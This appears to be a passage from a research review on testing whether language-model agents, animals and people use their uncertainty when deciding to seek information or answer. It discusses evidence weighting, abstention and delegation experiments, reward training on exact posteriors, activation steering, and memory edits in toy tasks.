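An ideal observer gives its first estimate a weight equal to the number of tosses behind it. After 48 heads in 64 tosses, the observer estimates a 74% chance of heads. If only 4 of the next 16 tosses are heads, the estimate falls to 65%. It would fall to about 44% if the first estimate had a weight of only 9 tosses, and to about 70% if it had a weight of 151.

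The weight the models actually gave the evidence varied almost this much. Across the nine models, 64 tosses counted as 20 to 53 when shown as a list and as 9 to 151 when shown as a summary. The largest models came no closer to 64 than the smallest. The smaller models gave a summary the weight of a few dozen tosses whether it reported 8 or 64. So evidence often shifted the models' estimates too much or too little, even when their current estimate was reasonable.

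When the models first wrote out the counts in their reasoning, the weight came close to the ideal, at 58 to 67 for both forms of evidence. If a written count was wrong, the answer followed it. Li and colleagues conclude that the models keep an answer but not the evidence for it, and recover the weight from the text they reread. This fits Guiomar and colleagues' finding that reasoning mainly helps inference, because reasoning lets the model write down a summary of the evidence.

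### Asking or shooting

In many real tasks, an agent also has to decide when to stop gathering information. *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* (Grand, Pepe and colleagues, 2026) introduces a cooperative version of Battleship to study this decision in language models and people. One player, the Captain, has to find hidden ships and can either ask a question or fire at a square. The other, the Spotter, answers the questions.

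In a simplified version of the game, whether the Captain should ask or shoot depends on how uncertain it is. Suppose that a ship occupies one square, all the remaining squares are equally likely, asking and shooting each take one turn, and a good question halves the possibilities. With eight squares left, the Captain needs an average of 3.5 turns to hit the ship if it asks first, and at least 3.9 if it shoots first. With two squares left, it needs an average of 2 turns if it asks first, and 1.5 if it shoots at once. The Captain should therefore ask in the first case and shoot in the second, even if its best guess is square A5 in both. A Captain that always asks three questions and then shoots could look equally sensible, so an experimenter would have to vary how much the questions reveal to tell the two apart.

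### Teaching an agent when to answer

The cups game involves the same choice between looking again and answering. Sin and colleagues used it, among other tasks, to study why visual language models answer before they have enough evidence. The models often answered while several possibilities remained on the list of possible answers they had written, even though they were instructed to wait until the evidence identified the answer.

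Ordinary reward training does little to stop agents from answering too early. If the cylinder is under either cup 2 or cup 4, a guess is right half the time, and a reward for correct final answers is the same for a lucky guess as for a careful search. An agent that searches carefully but misreads the last cup gets no reward.

Sin and colleagues' alternative uses the simulator's game rules to list every possible hidden answer, then deletes those that contradict what the agent has seen. The probabilities of the remaining answers form the exact posterior, which is the belief state of an ideal observer. The posterior doesn't depend on where the cylinder actually is.

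A teacher program then works out what an agent with this belief should do. It values an answer by the logarithm of its chance of being right, with a small discount for time, and values a lift by averaging over what the lift might reveal. With two cups left, naming one has a value of $\log\tfrac12$, or about −0.69, before the discount. Lifting one reveals the answer, so its value is close to zero. The teacher converts such values into a probability for each kind of action, and the reward for the agent's action $u$ is

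$$R=\log \pi^*(u\mid b)$$

where $b$ is the exact posterior and $\pi^*$ is the teacher's policy. In the cups example, lifting cup 2 or cup 4 gets a reward of 0. Naming either cup gets −7.42, because the teacher would name that particular cup only about once in 1,700 times. The penalty is the same whether the guess is right or wrong. During training, the agent tries several responses to the same history, and the update makes those with higher rewards more likely.

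Sin and colleagues trained three models on a set of hidden-object and navigation games called HiddenGames. They then tested the models on new games of the same kind and on two benchmarks not used in training. In Pro-Worlds, the agent explores a large picture through a small window, and in RoboQuest, it searches and tests objects in simulated kitchens. Training raised accuracy by an average of 17.1 percentage points, while a similar learning method that rewarded only correct final answers lowered it by 1.0 points.

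### Why the trained agents did better

The trained agents might have improved because they read the evidence better, chose more informative actions, or waited longer before answering. To find out, Sin and colleagues grouped answers by how much evidence the agent had when it gave them. They then measured how much of the improvement came from answering with more evidence and how much came from answering more accurately at the same level of evidence. Suppose an agent is right 10% of the time with weak evidence and 80% of the time with strong evidence. If the share of its answers given with strong evidence rises from 20% to 60%, its accuracy rises from 24% to 52%, even though it reads the evidence no better than before.

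The table shows nearly all of the real gain came from waiting. Evidence counts as sufficient in the first two benchmarks when the most likely answer has a probability of at least 0.95, and in RoboQuest when the agent has met all the task's evidence requirements.

| Benchmark | Answered with sufficient evidence, before training | After training | Gain from having more evidence | Gain at the same level of evidence |
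|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenGames | 8% | 51% | +26.7 points | −8.5 points |
| Pro-Worlds | 0.4% | 12% | +15.8 points | −2.8 points |
| RoboQuest | 36% | 74% | +31.8 points | +0.3 points |

Training barely improved the agents' choice of where to look. In HiddenGames, the trained agents picked one of the teacher's best actions in 40% of situations, compared with 37% for the untrained models. In Pro-Worlds, the figures were 53% and 52%. The reward gave them little incentive to improve, because testing any new object was equally useful on the tabletop tasks, which include the cups, and in other games a wasted step reduced the reward far less than answering too soon.

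The trained agents' lists of possible answers were not consistently more accurate either. Over all turns in HiddenGames, the share of exactly correct lists rose with training from 48% to 60% for one model but fell slightly for the other two. But in situations that both the trained and untrained agents reached, the trained agents less often narrowed the list to one answer too early.

Training had its largest effect on whether the agents acted on their lists. Before training, they answered on 3 to 68% of turns where the evidence was insufficient and their list still named several answers. After training, they did so on 0.1 to 2.2% of such turns. Sin and colleagues estimate that acting on the list accounts for 53 to 83% of the drop in early answers on the tabletop tasks and nearly all of it in Pro-Worlds.

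So an agent can fail to check even though it has information about its own uncertainty. The untrained models could often list which answers remained possible, though their early answers alone would not have revealed this. Training mostly taught them to act on that information. But this doesn't prove that the networks used their lists when choosing. The update trained the list and the action together, so the two might have come to agree for some other reason.

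On the tabletop tasks, when the list a trained agent had written named a single answer, the agent answered on 78.6% of turns if the evidence settled the matter and 78.5% if it didn't. So, at least on these tasks, the agents weren't simply reluctant to answer. Their decision to answer followed the list, including its mistakes, and showed no sign of a separate, more accurate measure of doubt.

Their extra checks were not very searching either. In 46 of the 48 cases where Qwen3-VL-4B, one of the trained models, had narrowed its list to one cup but looked again before answering, it lifted that cup. Call's apes similarly looked into the tube that already held the food. But on the tabletop tasks, this model's extra checks rarely corrected a wrong list.

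The agents also continued searching when it was no longer useful. In MineSweeper, where they have to locate hidden mines, they rarely gathered enough evidence and answered in only 3 to 16% of games. One model played 81 games without ever answering, and in 44 of them its last ten turns added no evidence. An agent that weighed the value of information would have given its best guess before time ran out, since not answering earned nothing. The trained agents behaved more as if they followed a rule to keep searching while several answers remained possible, whether or not searching could reduce that uncertainty.

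Rewarding the agents for accurate lists didn't help. In one test, a model trained only on the quality of its list scored 24.6% on HiddenGames, compared with 24.5% for the untrained model. The list also can't show that cup 2 is much more likely than cup 4, only that both are possible.

### Handing a question to a teammate

A language model may produce written lists and confidence ratings by imitating how people write, which is a problem for researchers. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, avoided them by adapting the opt-out tests used with animals. In the Delegate Game, a model either answers a hard question itself or hands it over to a teammate, with the goal of getting as many right answers as possible for the team. It first sees how well the teammate did on earlier questions. If the teammate is right half the time, the model should hand over any question it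 is less than 50% likely to get right.

Ackerman first had models from six companies answer science and general-knowledge questions alone, which showed which questions they could answer. He then gave them the same questions with the option of delegating to a teammate. A model that can tell what it knows should keep the questions it can answer and delegate the rest.

But a model could also delegate questions that merely look hard, so Ackerman controlled for the topic, the type of answer, the length of the question and the share of non-letter characters. For the science questions, he also controlled for how difficult people had rated them. Where a model's output probabilities were available, he added the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer as a control. He then calculated partial correlations, which measure how closely two things are related after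 accounting for the control variables.

Even with these controls, many models delegated fewer of the questions they had answered correctly before, but the relationship was weak. The highest partial correlation with correctness for any model on any set of questions was 0.3, so correctness accounted for at most about 9% of the remaining variation in what a model delegated. Few models showed a reliable effect on all four sets.

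Correctness is a poor measure of confidence, because a model can be confidently wrong or make a lucky guess. For some models, Ackerman could instead measure uncertainty by the entropy of the probabilities they had assigned to the possible answers in the earlier test. The partial correlation between this entropy and delegation reached almost 0.5 for the best model. Some models' choices apparently reflected a signal related to confidence, but that signal was a mediocre predictor of whether they were right.

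The models also relied on misleading signs of difficulty. Nearly 30% of the question features that significantly predicted delegation did so in the wrong direction. For example, several models were more likely to delegate questions with numerical answers, although they were better than average at those. Some models, especially OpenAI's, were reluctant to delegate at all, which would hide any confidence signal they had. When the models chose to answer, nearly 30% of their answers differed from the ones they had given before, so their confidence may have changed too.

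A simpler explanation resembles Crystal and Foote's account of animals. If the model must output either an answer or a word for "delegate", these options compete, so when no answer is strong, the model may delegate without assessing its confidence. Ackerman tested this with a version in which the model first chose only between answering and delegating, and models could still succeed. This makes it less likely that simple competition is the whole explanation, though a weak answer could still influence the decision inside the network.

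*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports a similar pattern when models could decline to answer. The researchers first measured the models' confidence without offering that option. When they allowed the models to abstain, the models behaved as if they answered only when their confidence was above a threshold. This pattern does not establish whether confidence causes the decision.

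### Checking because the text or the program calls for it

A language model can also appear to track uncertainty by copying what a careful person would write. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues) illustrates good questioning with a patient whose arm hurts. The model asks where the pain is worst, whether the fingers change colour in the cold, and whether anything clicks when a finger bends. It then suggests trigger finger, a condition in which a finger catches as it moves. A model could have learned this sequence of questions from medical writing without tracking how likely each diagnosis was.

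An experimenter could put the answer to one of the questions in the patient's first message. A model that follows a fixed script might ask the question anyway. But a model could skip it just by avoiding questions that have already been answered, so a better test would provide different information that makes the question pointless. For instance, if the patient mentions an X-ray that settles the diagnosis, an agent that asks because it is uncertain should stop asking about symptoms.

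The experimenter's instructions can also produce checking. In one version, Austin and colleagues added a warning that names might mislead, and in another they added "Make sure to explore". A model that then tries every option may only be following instructions. Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues (2026), in *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*, required 32 models to request patient data over three rounds before making a diagnosis. A request in each round shows that a model followed the procedure, so the useful evidence is which data it requests and whether its requests change with the case.

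Sin and colleagues tested a check built into the program that runs the agent. The program rejected the agent's first answer and prompted the agent to make sure the evidence was sufficient. This raised the untrained models' accuracy by 6 to 11 percentage points in RoboQuest, but changed it by less than 2 points in the other two benchmarks. On the tabletop tasks, the models resumed searching in only 2 to 17% of the games where the program intervened, and otherwise repeated an answer. The program couldn't read the evidence, so it prompted a check whether or not one was needed.

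Other agents rely much more on a planner outside the model to choose their questions. *InfoGatherer* (2026) describes a system that uses documents to estimate how likely each hypothesis is and selects follow-up questions by how much information they should provide. On legal cases, the small model gpt-5-nano succeeded 67% of the time with this system and took an average of 5.9 turns. With another questioning method, MediQ, it succeeded 27% of the time and took 9.4 turns. Because the model was the same in both cases, the number and quality of its questions can't be credited to the model alone. To find out what the model contributes, a researcher would have to remove the outside planner or give the model a choice that the planner doesn't make.

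Training can also teach a model to appear to explore. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) describes language models rewarded for imitating an ideal player such as the upper-confidence-bound rule. They performed about as well as standard exploration algorithms, even in games six times longer than those in training. The models may have learned to calculate how uncertain each option is, or just to favour options that appear less often in the text. These two strategies would look the same until an experimenter gave two options equally long histories but made the payouts of one much more variable.

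## Experiments that change an agent's internal state

An intervention changes an agent's memory or activations directly, without changing its observations. If a researcher changes the agent's internal measure of uncertainty while keeping its best guess the same, an agent that uses that measure should check more often when it is raised and less often when it is lowered.

### Exchanging memories in the tiger problem

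Suppose a recurrent agent has learned the tiger problem and goes through the two matched histories described earlier, right-left-left in one episode and left-left-left in another. The researcher stops both episodes after the third growl, swaps the agent's memories between them and lets the agent continue.

| Growls the agent heard | Memory it has when it acts | Lead in that memory | Predicted action |
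|---|---|---|---|
| right-left-left | its own | 1 | listen |
| left-left-left | its own | 3 | open the right-hand door |
| right-left-left | from left-left-left | 3 | open the right-hand door |
| left-left-left | from right-left-left | 1 | listen |
| right-left-left | from left-right-left | 1 | listen |

In the third row, the agent opens a door when the probability that the tiger is on the left is only 0.85, and it loses 6.5 on average. A successful edit therefore makes the agent do predictably worse.

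The last row is a control. The sequences right-left-left and left-right-left have the same lead and the same final growl, so exchanging the memories they produce should not change the agent's choice. If it does, either the choice depends on the order of the growls or the exchange itself disturbs the network.

The next growl provides another check. Suppose the agent has heard three growls from the left, has received the memory with a lead of one, listens again, and hears a growl from the right. If the edit changed its lead to one, the lead falls to zero and the agent should keep listening. If the edit only triggered one extra listen, the lead would fall from three to two and the agent would open the right-hand door.

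However, exchanging whole memories doesn't show that uncertainty in particular affects the agent's behavior. A recurrent agent's action depends only on its memory and current input, apart from any randomness in how it chooses. If the input stays the same, any change in behavior must therefore come from the new memory, whatever that memory contains. The two memories in the example differ in their lead, but also in the first growl and in whether the growls ever changed sides. To test the effect of uncertainty, the researcher has to exchange only the part of the memory that carries it.

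A probe can suggest which part that is. If a linear probe reads the lead from the memory $m$ using a list of weights $w$, the partial exchange is

$$m'=m+\frac{w\cdot m_d-w\cdot m}{w\cdot w}\,w$$

where $m_d$ is the memory from the other episode. The probe now reads the other episode's lead, and everything at right angles to $w$ stays as it was. If the agent's choices change as the table predicts, they depend on something along $w$. If they don't change, the agent may be using a second copy of the lead that the probe missed, so a null result is weaker evidence.

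### Shifting, erasing and restoring

A researcher can also shift the memory by a chosen amount along the probe's direction. In the tiger problem, the agent should then switch from listening to opening a door somewhere between a lead of one and a lead of two. A shift of the same length in a random direction should not cause this switch.

The effect of the shift can depend on which door leads, because a network may store the lead as one number that is positive when the left leads and negative when the right does. Adding two to that number turns a left lead of one into a left lead of three, which makes the agent surer. But it turns a right lead of one into a left lead of one, which reverses the agent's best guess without changing its uncertainty. The researcher should therefore test the shift both when the left leads and when the right leads, and in some episodes make the agent choose a door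 immediately to check that its best guess hasn't changed.

Erasing sets the component to its average over many episodes, so that it no longer reflects what the agent has heard. The average of a signed lead is zero. If the researcher erases the lead after every growl, each new growl brings it only to one, and the agent should listen forever. But erasing a signed lead also removes the agent's best guess, so testing uncertainty alone would require a network that stores the size of the lead separately from its side. The controls are to erase a random component of the same size and to train a new probe on the edited memories to check whether they still hold the lead in another form.

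Restoring puts the erased value back. If normal behaviour returns, the erasure probably did no other damage. A stricter version uses a value from a different episode with the same lead, which should restore normal behaviour just as well. A value from an episode with a different lead should produce the behaviour that suits that lead.

No published experiment seems to have edited a recurrent agent's internal state and then measured how often it sought information, although one may exist. Mikulik and colleagues put artificial memories into networks in their two-way translation test, but they measured how closely the networks' behaviour matched an ideal agent's.

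*Belief-State RWKV for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) describes an agent that would suit the experiment well. The agent receives noisy observations of a hidden label, −1 or +1, and decides when to stop and guess. The amount of noise differs between episodes, and the agent can't observe it directly. Its memory stores a running mean and a running measure of uncertainty separately, so a researcher could double the uncertainty, leave the mean alone and see whether the agent waits longer. The pilot compared performance, and an agent with a single summary of the evidence did better overall, while the one with separate statistics did slightly better when the noise was strongest.

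### Making a language model less decided

Language models are harder to edit in this way because they keep using the old evidence in the conversation. Activation steering deals with this by repeatedly adding the same vector to a model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes to produce each word, as it generates text.

*Controlling Large Language Model Agents with Entropic Activation Steering* (Rahn, D'Oro and Bellemare, 2024) applied the method to exploration. In each round, the agent, the language model Mixtral-8x7B, wrote a short thought and then pressed one of two buttons. Each button's payouts varied around a fixed average with a standard deviation of 10. Without steering, the agent soon settled on one button, even when both averages were 100. When the averages were 99 and 101, it often settled on the worse button. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes the choice of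 each word more random, hardly changed this.

To build their vector, Rahn and colleagues recorded the activations $z_t$ just before each choice. They also had the model write 25 responses to the same history and calculated the entropy $h_t$ of the resulting presses, which is 0 if all the responses choose the same button and about 0.69 if they split evenly. The steering vector is

$$u=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{\text{runs}}\sum_t h_t\,(z_t-\bar z)$$

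where $\bar z$ is the average activation over the run and $Z$ is the sum of the entropies. Adding $u$ to the activations should move the model towards the state it is in when its choices vary most.

The steered agent's presses became more varied, and it took longer to settle on a button. The words typical of its thoughts shifted from ones like "reinforces" and "maximize" to ones like "uncertainty" and "volatility". In one example, it pressed the first button again to help it decide whether to explore further. A vector with the same numbers in a shuffled order had no effect, so the effect depended on the vector's direction. Vectors also transferred between the game with buttons and the same game described as slot machines, so they probably did not encode particular words.

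Rahn and colleagues conclude that the model explicitly represents uncertainty about its decisions. But the entropy of its presses measures how undecided it is, which can differ from how much it has left to learn. An agent that is certain both buttons yield exactly 100 may press each equally often, giving the maximum entropy. If an agent knows one button well and wants to learn about the other, it may press the unfamiliar one every time, and the entropy is then zero.

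The vector might also encode how early in the game it is. The agent's entropy fell quickly over a run, so high entropy mostly came with a short history. Suppose that a run lasts three rounds and the entropies are 0.69, 0.33 and 0. Apart from the division by $Z$, the formula then gives

$$u=0.35\,z_1-0.01\,z_2-0.34\,z_3$$

which is close to the activation in the first round minus the activation in the last. Adding such a vector may make the model behave as it does at the start of a game. The shuffled vector doesn't control for this, and neither does the switch to slot machines, because both games have early and late rounds. A better contrast would come from histories of the same length that leave different amounts to learn.

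The outcome is also ambiguous, because more varied presses could mean that steering increased random exploration, directed exploration or both. Researchers could test for directed exploration by giving the agent histories like those in the Horizon Task, where one button has been pressed less often and has paid less on average. Noise alone can't make the agent choose that button more than half the time, so if steering made it do so, steering would have increased directed exploration.

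### Steering confidence and abstention

Kumaran and colleagues ran a more thorough, four-phase experiment on whether models use their confidence when they decide not to answer (*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*).

In the first phase, models answered 1,000 factual questions, each with four options, and could not decline to answer. The researchers used a separate set of questions to adjust the probability each model gave its chosen option so that it matched how often the model was right. They also asked each model afterwards to rate its confidence in words, from "No chance" to "Almost certain".

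The second phase added a fifth option for the models to choose if they saw no clearly correct answer. Every question had a right answer, but the instructions included the phrase "better to be safe than sorry". GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions. Its confidence in the first phase predicted which questions it abstained on. The effect of confidence was about ten times as large as that of the question's difficulty, its wording or how easily a Wikipedia search turned up relevant text. GPT-4o was as likely to abstain as to answer when its confidence was about 77%.

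For the third phase, the researchers needed access to a model's activations, so they used Gemma 3 27B. They ranked questions by the margin

$$m=\max_{i\le 4} C_i-C_{\text{abstain}}$$

where $C_i$ is the model's confidence in answer $i$. They selected 25 questions with a high margin and 25 with a low one, all of which the model had answered correctly. The steering vector was the difference between the average activations of the two groups, scaled to a few percent of the normal size of the activations.

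On 500 other questions, Gemma abstained 28.2% of the time without steering, 66.5% with the strongest push towards low confidence and 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence. This is much better evidence that confidence plays a causal role in abstention than the correlation in the second phase, because the questions and instructions stayed the same.

It is less clear what the vector changed. Kumaran and colleagues used a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through measured variables. They attributed 67% of the effect to confidence moving between the real answers and the abstention option. They attributed another 26% to a change in policy, meaning that the model became more or less likely to abstain at the same level of confidence in its best answer.

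The 67% doesn't show that the model became more or less confident in its answers, because the measure of confidence includes the abstention option. Gemma always gave the option with the highest probability. Suppose it assigns 0.35 to its best answer and 0.30 to abstaining, and an edit moves 0.06 from the answer to abstaining. The probabilities become 0.29 and 0.36, so the model abstains. The analysis would count this as a shift in confidence, even if the edit had only made the model more likely to print "5", the label for abstaining.

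The choice of questions reduces this problem somewhat. The model answered all 50, and its confidence in the best answer differed more between the two groups (0.64 against 0.29) than its confidence in abstaining did (0.12 against 0.27). But the margin still combines both confidences. A vector built from the first phase, when the model couldn't abstain, would be a cleaner test. The researchers chose the second phase because steering vectors usually work best in the context they come from.

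The results also show that a model can act on a poor measure of uncertainty. With the strongest push towards low confidence, Gemma answered 33.5% of the questions and got 59.2% of those right. With the strongest push towards high confidence, it answered 93% and got 53.7% right. If it gave the same answers in both cases, it was right on about 51% of the questions it answered only when pushed towards high confidence. These were nearly as easy as the ones it answered in both cases, so it was not good at choosing to abstain on the questions it would get wrong.

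In the fourth phase, the researchers told the models to abstain whenever their confidence was below a stated threshold. The threshold and GPT-4o's earlier confidence affected its decisions by similar amounts. But GPT-4o was far too cautious. When its confidence was 80%, it abstained half the time at a threshold of only 46%.

The instructions in this phase described the fifth option as asking an all-knowing model for advice, which sounds like information-seeking, but the model's whole response was one number, so it could not have used any advice. The steering experiment used the second phase's instructions, where abstaining only avoided an error. An agent should abstain when it is likely to be wrong, but should ask only when the reply could improve its choice enough to justify asking. To test this, a researcher could apply Gemma's steering vector when some of the available helpers know the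 answer and others are guessing. If the vector changes the model's uncertainty, the model should ask the knowledgeable helpers more often and still ignore the others.

### Edits that make a model ask

Riedler, Antonelli and colleagues (2026), in *AmbiSteer*, measured how often models asked for information after an edit. They showed three vision-language models pictures with ambiguous questions, such as what "the man" is holding when the picture contains several men. A model can ask which man the user means or pick one. Without prompting or steering, the models almost never asked.

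The researchers built their vector from pairs of responses to the same picture and question, one that asked for clarification and one that committed to a single man. In the layers they steered, this direction separated the two kinds of response with an accuracy of at least 99.2%. Yet adding the vector alone made the models ask for clarification on fewer than 20% of ambiguous questions. Qwen3-VL asked on 3% with steering alone, 44% with only an instruction to ask when the question was unclear, and 92% with both. A direction in a model's internal activity can therefore distinguish two behaviours almost perfectly but have little power to produce either of them by itself.

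The picture and question were the same within each pair, so the vector reflects the difference between asking and committing to an answer, not between being unsure and being sure. The vector also made models ask about questions that were already clear. This experiment therefore isn't the test of uncertainty that the tiger example calls for.

To prevent that, Riedler and colleagues trained a classifier to detect ambiguity from Qwen3-VL's activations, and used its output to steer the models towards or away from asking. Across models and two kinds of ambiguity-aware response, the share of questions handled properly rose from 59% to 77%. Here the researchers' program linked uncertainty to asking. The models' activations contained information about ambiguity that had barely affected their behaviour without this steering.

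Other edits change how a model describes uncertainty. In *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* (2026), a model was asked when the current Dalai Lama was born. Its responses normally identified no ambiguity in the question. With an "ambiguity" vector added, its response called the question ambiguous because different people had held the title, even though the word "current" specifies which one.

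In *U-Space*, Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) found the directions in a model's activations that promote words of doubt and subtracted those that promote words of certainty. This gave them separate vectors for ambiguity, missing information, conflicting evidence and general uncertainty. Steering a model with these vectors could make it hesitate and lose confidence even on simple questions. But because the vectors are derived from words, they may mainly make the model sound unsure. If they change more than its wording, the missing-information vector should make an agent look for a new fact, and the conflicting-evidence vector should make it recheck the facts it has.

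### Interventions on animals and people

Experimenters can prevent a monkey from forming a memory. In Hampton's (2001) *Rhesus monkeys know when they remember*, a monkey sees a picture and later has to pick it out from several others. According to *Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?*, the monkeys could sometimes skip the test and take a less attractive food instead. They skipped it more often after long delays, when their memory was worse.

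Hampton and later researchers also left out the picture on some trials, so the monkeys had nothing to remember. The review *Metacognition in nonhuman primates* reports that monkeys tended to decline the test on these trials too. This counts against the explanation that monkeys learn over long training to decline a familiar kind of difficult trial, because a missing picture is a different kind of difficulty from a long delay. Templer and Hampton (2011) set out to test that explanation in *Rhesus monkeys (Macaca mulatta) show robust evidence for memory awareness*.

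But leaving out the picture removes the monkey's best guess as well as its confidence in that guess. The monkey could follow the rule "if no picture comes to mind, skip the test", just as an ape could look into the tubes whenever it had no stored location. The monkey may also notice that the trial began strangely. A closer match to the tiger experiment would weaken the monkey's memory of the picture but leave it strong enough that the monkey still usually picked the right one.

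White, Bromberg-Martin and colleagues (2019), in *A neural network for information seeking*, intervened in the brains of monkeys. They first recorded neurons in three connected brain areas while pictures signalled a 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% chance of juice. Many of these neurons responded most at 50%, less at 25% and 75%, and least when the outcome was certain. This pattern distinguishes uncertainty from the best guess fairly well, because chances of 25% and 75% are equally uncertain but favour opposite outcomes. Many of the neurons also became steadily more or less active as the time to learn the outcome approached.

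White and colleagues showed monkeys pictures that each signalled a 50% chance of juice. Looking at some pictures revealed the outcome early, while looking at others revealed nothing. The monkeys looked faster at the informative ones, although what they learned couldn't change whether they got juice. In 17 sessions, the researchers injected muscimol, which temporarily silences neurons, into part of the striatum or part of the pallidum on one side of the brain. The preference for informative pictures weakened on the opposite side of the monkey's view but not on the same side. The preference didn't change in 26 control sessions without the drug.

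The difference between the two sides makes a general loss of motivation an unlikely explanation. Silencing the striatum with the drug made the monkeys slower to look at informative pictures, and silencing the pallidum made them faster to look at uninformative ones. So these areas help cause information-seeking. But the monkeys may have been just as unsure about the juice as before and less driven to find out. Every picture in this part of the experiment had the same 50% chance, so the results can't show whether the drug changed how looking depends on uncertainty.

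Zajkowski and colleagues analysed complete data from 25 people who played the Horizon Task twice, once after inhibitory magnetic stimulation of the right frontopolar cortex and once after control stimulation at the top of the head. Frontopolar stimulation reduced the information bonus in long games by about 4.8 points and left decision noise unchanged. In this version of the task, the earlier payouts disappeared from the screen, so players had to remember what they had learned about each machine.

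A smaller bonus could mean that players were less aware of their uncertainty, less interested in reducing it or less able to plan ahead. It could also partly reflect what they expected from a machine before playing it. Someone with low expectations will give a lower estimate to the machine with only one payout, which looks much like a smaller bonus. Zajkowski and colleagues found that this could not explain the effect in long games. They also caution that magnetic stimulation spreads, so nearby or connected brain areas may have contributed.

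Other studies have found mixed results. Ainsworth, Galeazzi and colleagues (2025), in *Transient frontopolar cortex stimulation induces prolonged disruption to counterfactual processing*, gave two macaques a card-sorting task in which the correct rule changed from time to time. After brief electrical stimulation of the frontopolar cortex, the monkeys tried the alternative rule less often and adapted more slowly when it became correct. *No effect of preliminarily simulated cathodal HD-tDCS on the frontopolar cortex* reports that a weak inhibitory current had no significant effect on people's exploration in a task with changing rules. This null result doesn't directly contradict Zajkowski and colleagues, because the null study measured exploration by the randomness of choices and by a model's estimates of how reliable each set of rules was, not by a preference for the less-known option.

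### Using edits and behavioural tests together

An edit can separate quantities that normally change together. In the tiger problem, a long run of growls from one side increases both the lead and the time the agent has spent listening. A researcher can change one of these in memory without changing the other, whereas a behavioural test has to find histories in which the two happen to vary separately. But an edit doesn't show where the quantity came from or whether it is accurate, as Gemma's poorly targeted abstentions illustrate. Changing the reliability of the growls is a better test of accuracy.

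Edits can mislead by putting an agent into a state it never normally reaches. An edited memory might combine a lead of four with a count of two growls, which is impossible, and the agent's next action may then be weak evidence of how it usually works. Strong steering can also break a model. When Rahn and colleagues steered their agent strongly enough, it stopped producing valid choices. Researchers can reduce this risk by making small edits, comparing the edited states with natural ones and checking that unrelated abilities survive.

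An edit can also make the agent more likely to check without making it any less sure. Varying the penalty for checking helps to detect this. Suppose an agent in the cups game has lifted every cup except cup 2, so it knows where the red cylinder is. The researcher edits its memory so that cups 2 and 4 seem equally likely to hold the cylinder. Cup 2 is still its best guess because it breaks ties in favour of the lower number. If a right answer is worth 1 point and each lift deducts 0.45, the agent should now lift a cup, since this raises its expected payoff from 0.50 to 0.55.

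Now suppose the edit makes cups 2, 3 and 4 seem equally likely. The agent is less sure than before, but it should answer at once. Guessing is worth 0.33, while lifting cups until it knows the answer is worth only 0.25, because it will often need two lifts. An edit that simply pushed the agent towards lifting wouldn't produce this reversal. Neither would a rule to keep lifting while several cups remain possible, even though an agent with that rule does use its uncertainty. If the agent stops lifting cups when the edit makes it less sure, it is weighing what the information is worth.
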